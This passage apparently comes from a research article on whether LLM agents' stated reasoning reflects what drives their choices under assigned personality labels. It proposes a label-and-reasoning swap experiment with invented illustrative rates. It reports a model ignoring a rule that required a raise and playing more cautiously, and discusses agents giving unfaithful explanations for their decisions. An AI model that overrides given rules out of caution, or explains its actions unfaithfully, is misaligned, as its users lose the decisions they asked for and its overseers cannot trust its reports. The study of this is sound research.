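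The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42 percent chance of winning, restated a rule that required a raise, and then only called, citing its hand's "marginal strength". Of 218 such departures from the rule, all but one were more cautious than the rule. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and leave out caveats cut these departures from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions. Wang takes this as evidence that hedging language overrides the rule. However, the new instruction also included an order that the player must raise when the rule requires it, and this stronger wording may have caused the improvement.

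Other evidence suggests that an agent's reasoning carries information about its behaviour. In Alisch and colleagues' study, probe readings of agents' private reasoning helped predict how much they would post. The length of the reasoning is a poorer guide. Besta and colleagues' introverted agents wrote longer rationales, but this doesn't show that they thought harder. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and found that its effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also planted errors in reasoning, links the reasoning's influence to the difficulty of the task. So even if reasoning affects a model's answers in arithmetic, it may not affect whether an agent declines an invitation.

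### Swapping the label and the reasoning separately

A personality label can affect a choice directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the choice. Comparing complete runs can't show which happened. In an example from *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), a model classified the same post as hate speech when playing a highly educated person, as merely offensive when playing someone with no formal education, and as normal when playing someone right-wing. Its reasoning changed along with its verdict, so the reasoning may have produced the verdict or only justified it.

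Zaman and Srivastava separated the two routes for planted cues by changing the cue while keeping the reasoning fixed, and then the reverse. With the professor's opinion as the cue, reasoning that never mentioned the professor still carried part of the effect. The same method would work for a personality label:

1. As in the earlier swap test, run the invitation from a saved state, 200 times with agent 34 as an ISTJ and 200 times as an ESFP, but also keep the reasoning from each run.
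2. Cut each piece of reasoning off before it states a decision, and remove any type names. Wang's results suggest that the agent would otherwise simply carry out the stated decision. Let the model finish from the shortened text under the original label, and record how often the agent declines.
3. Swap the label and keep the reasoning, so that an ESFP continues from an ISTJ's reasoning.
4. Keep the label and replace the reasoning, so that an ISTJ continues from an ESFP's reasoning.
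5. Remove both, so that an agent with no label chooses without any reasoning.

Let d(L, R) be the share of runs in which the agent declines with label L and reasoning R. The direct effect of the ISTJ label, compared with ESFP, is

d(ISTJ, ESFP reasoning) − d(ESFP, ESFP reasoning)

and its effect through the reasoning is

d(ESFP, ISTJ reasoning) − d(ESFP, ESFP reasoning)

The table gives four invented sets of refusal rates, with the label before the reasoning in each heading.

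| Result | ISTJ, ISTJ | ESFP, ISTJ | ISTJ, ESFP | ESFP, ESFP | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice follows the reasoning | 80% | 75% | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Choice follows the label | 80% | 35% | 75% | 30% | 35% |
| No change makes a difference | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Only removing both makes a difference | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

If the choice follows the reasoning, the effect through the reasoning is 75 − 30 = 45 points and the direct effect is 5, which is within the margin of error of about 9 points for 200 runs. The label then changed the choice by changing what the model wrote. A reason that credits personality may be faithful in this case, but the experimenter still has to find out which sentence affected the choice. Suppose that deleting "I'm reserved" leaves refusals at 80 percent, while deleting the plan to visit the caving club lowers them to 40 percent.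 The remark about being reserved then had no effect on the choice, even though it came from an ISTJ's reasoning.

If the choice follows the label, the label has a large effect on it and the agent's reasoning has very little. An agent that says it declined because it is an ISTJ has then named the right cause, but it would still have declined most of the time if it had reasoned like an ESFP.

If changing the assigned personality doesn't affect the agent's refusals, the refusals come from the situation or from the underlying model's tendencies. If the agent then gives its ISTJ label as the reason, that explanation is unfaithful, even if it suits the character.

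If refusals fall only when both the label and the reasoning are removed, then having some label or some reasoning raises refusals, but the personality type doesn't matter. La Cava and Tagarelli saw something similar when all sixteen type descriptions changed Vicuna's test result in the same way. Running the agent with only the label, and then with only the reasoning, would show which was responsible.

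The replacement reasoning has to go into the model's own trace. In a small comparison by Hao and colleagues, models attributed text in the user's message to the user, but treated the same text in the trace as their own thinking. Inserting text in the trace generally requires an open-weight model. The model may also detect a mismatch between the label and the reasoning and behave differently as a result, so the experimenter should check the traces for mentions of it.

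A persona's wording can also be tested separately from the attitude to risk it describes. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) studied trading agents with Myers-Briggs and Big Five personas. A memory feature worsened an aggressive trader's results by 0.131 on the benchmark's measure. When the researchers replaced the persona's vocabulary with a numerical target and a plain statement of its attitude to risk, the feature improved results slightly, by 0.028. An agent that blamed its results on its appetite for risk would have missed the effect of the wording.

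An explanation given after the choice can't be checked with the label-and-reasoning test, because it comes too late to affect the choice. The experimenter can instead ask the agent to predict, for example, whether it would have accepted the invitation as an ESFP, and then run that case. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own responses. The models' predictions improved even on prompts from a source not used in training, but training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. For personality labels, the questions should include situations in which the label has no effect. Anyone who knows the stereotype can predict that an ESFP will accept more invitations, so a correct answer to that question alone would not show that the model can identify what caused its choice.
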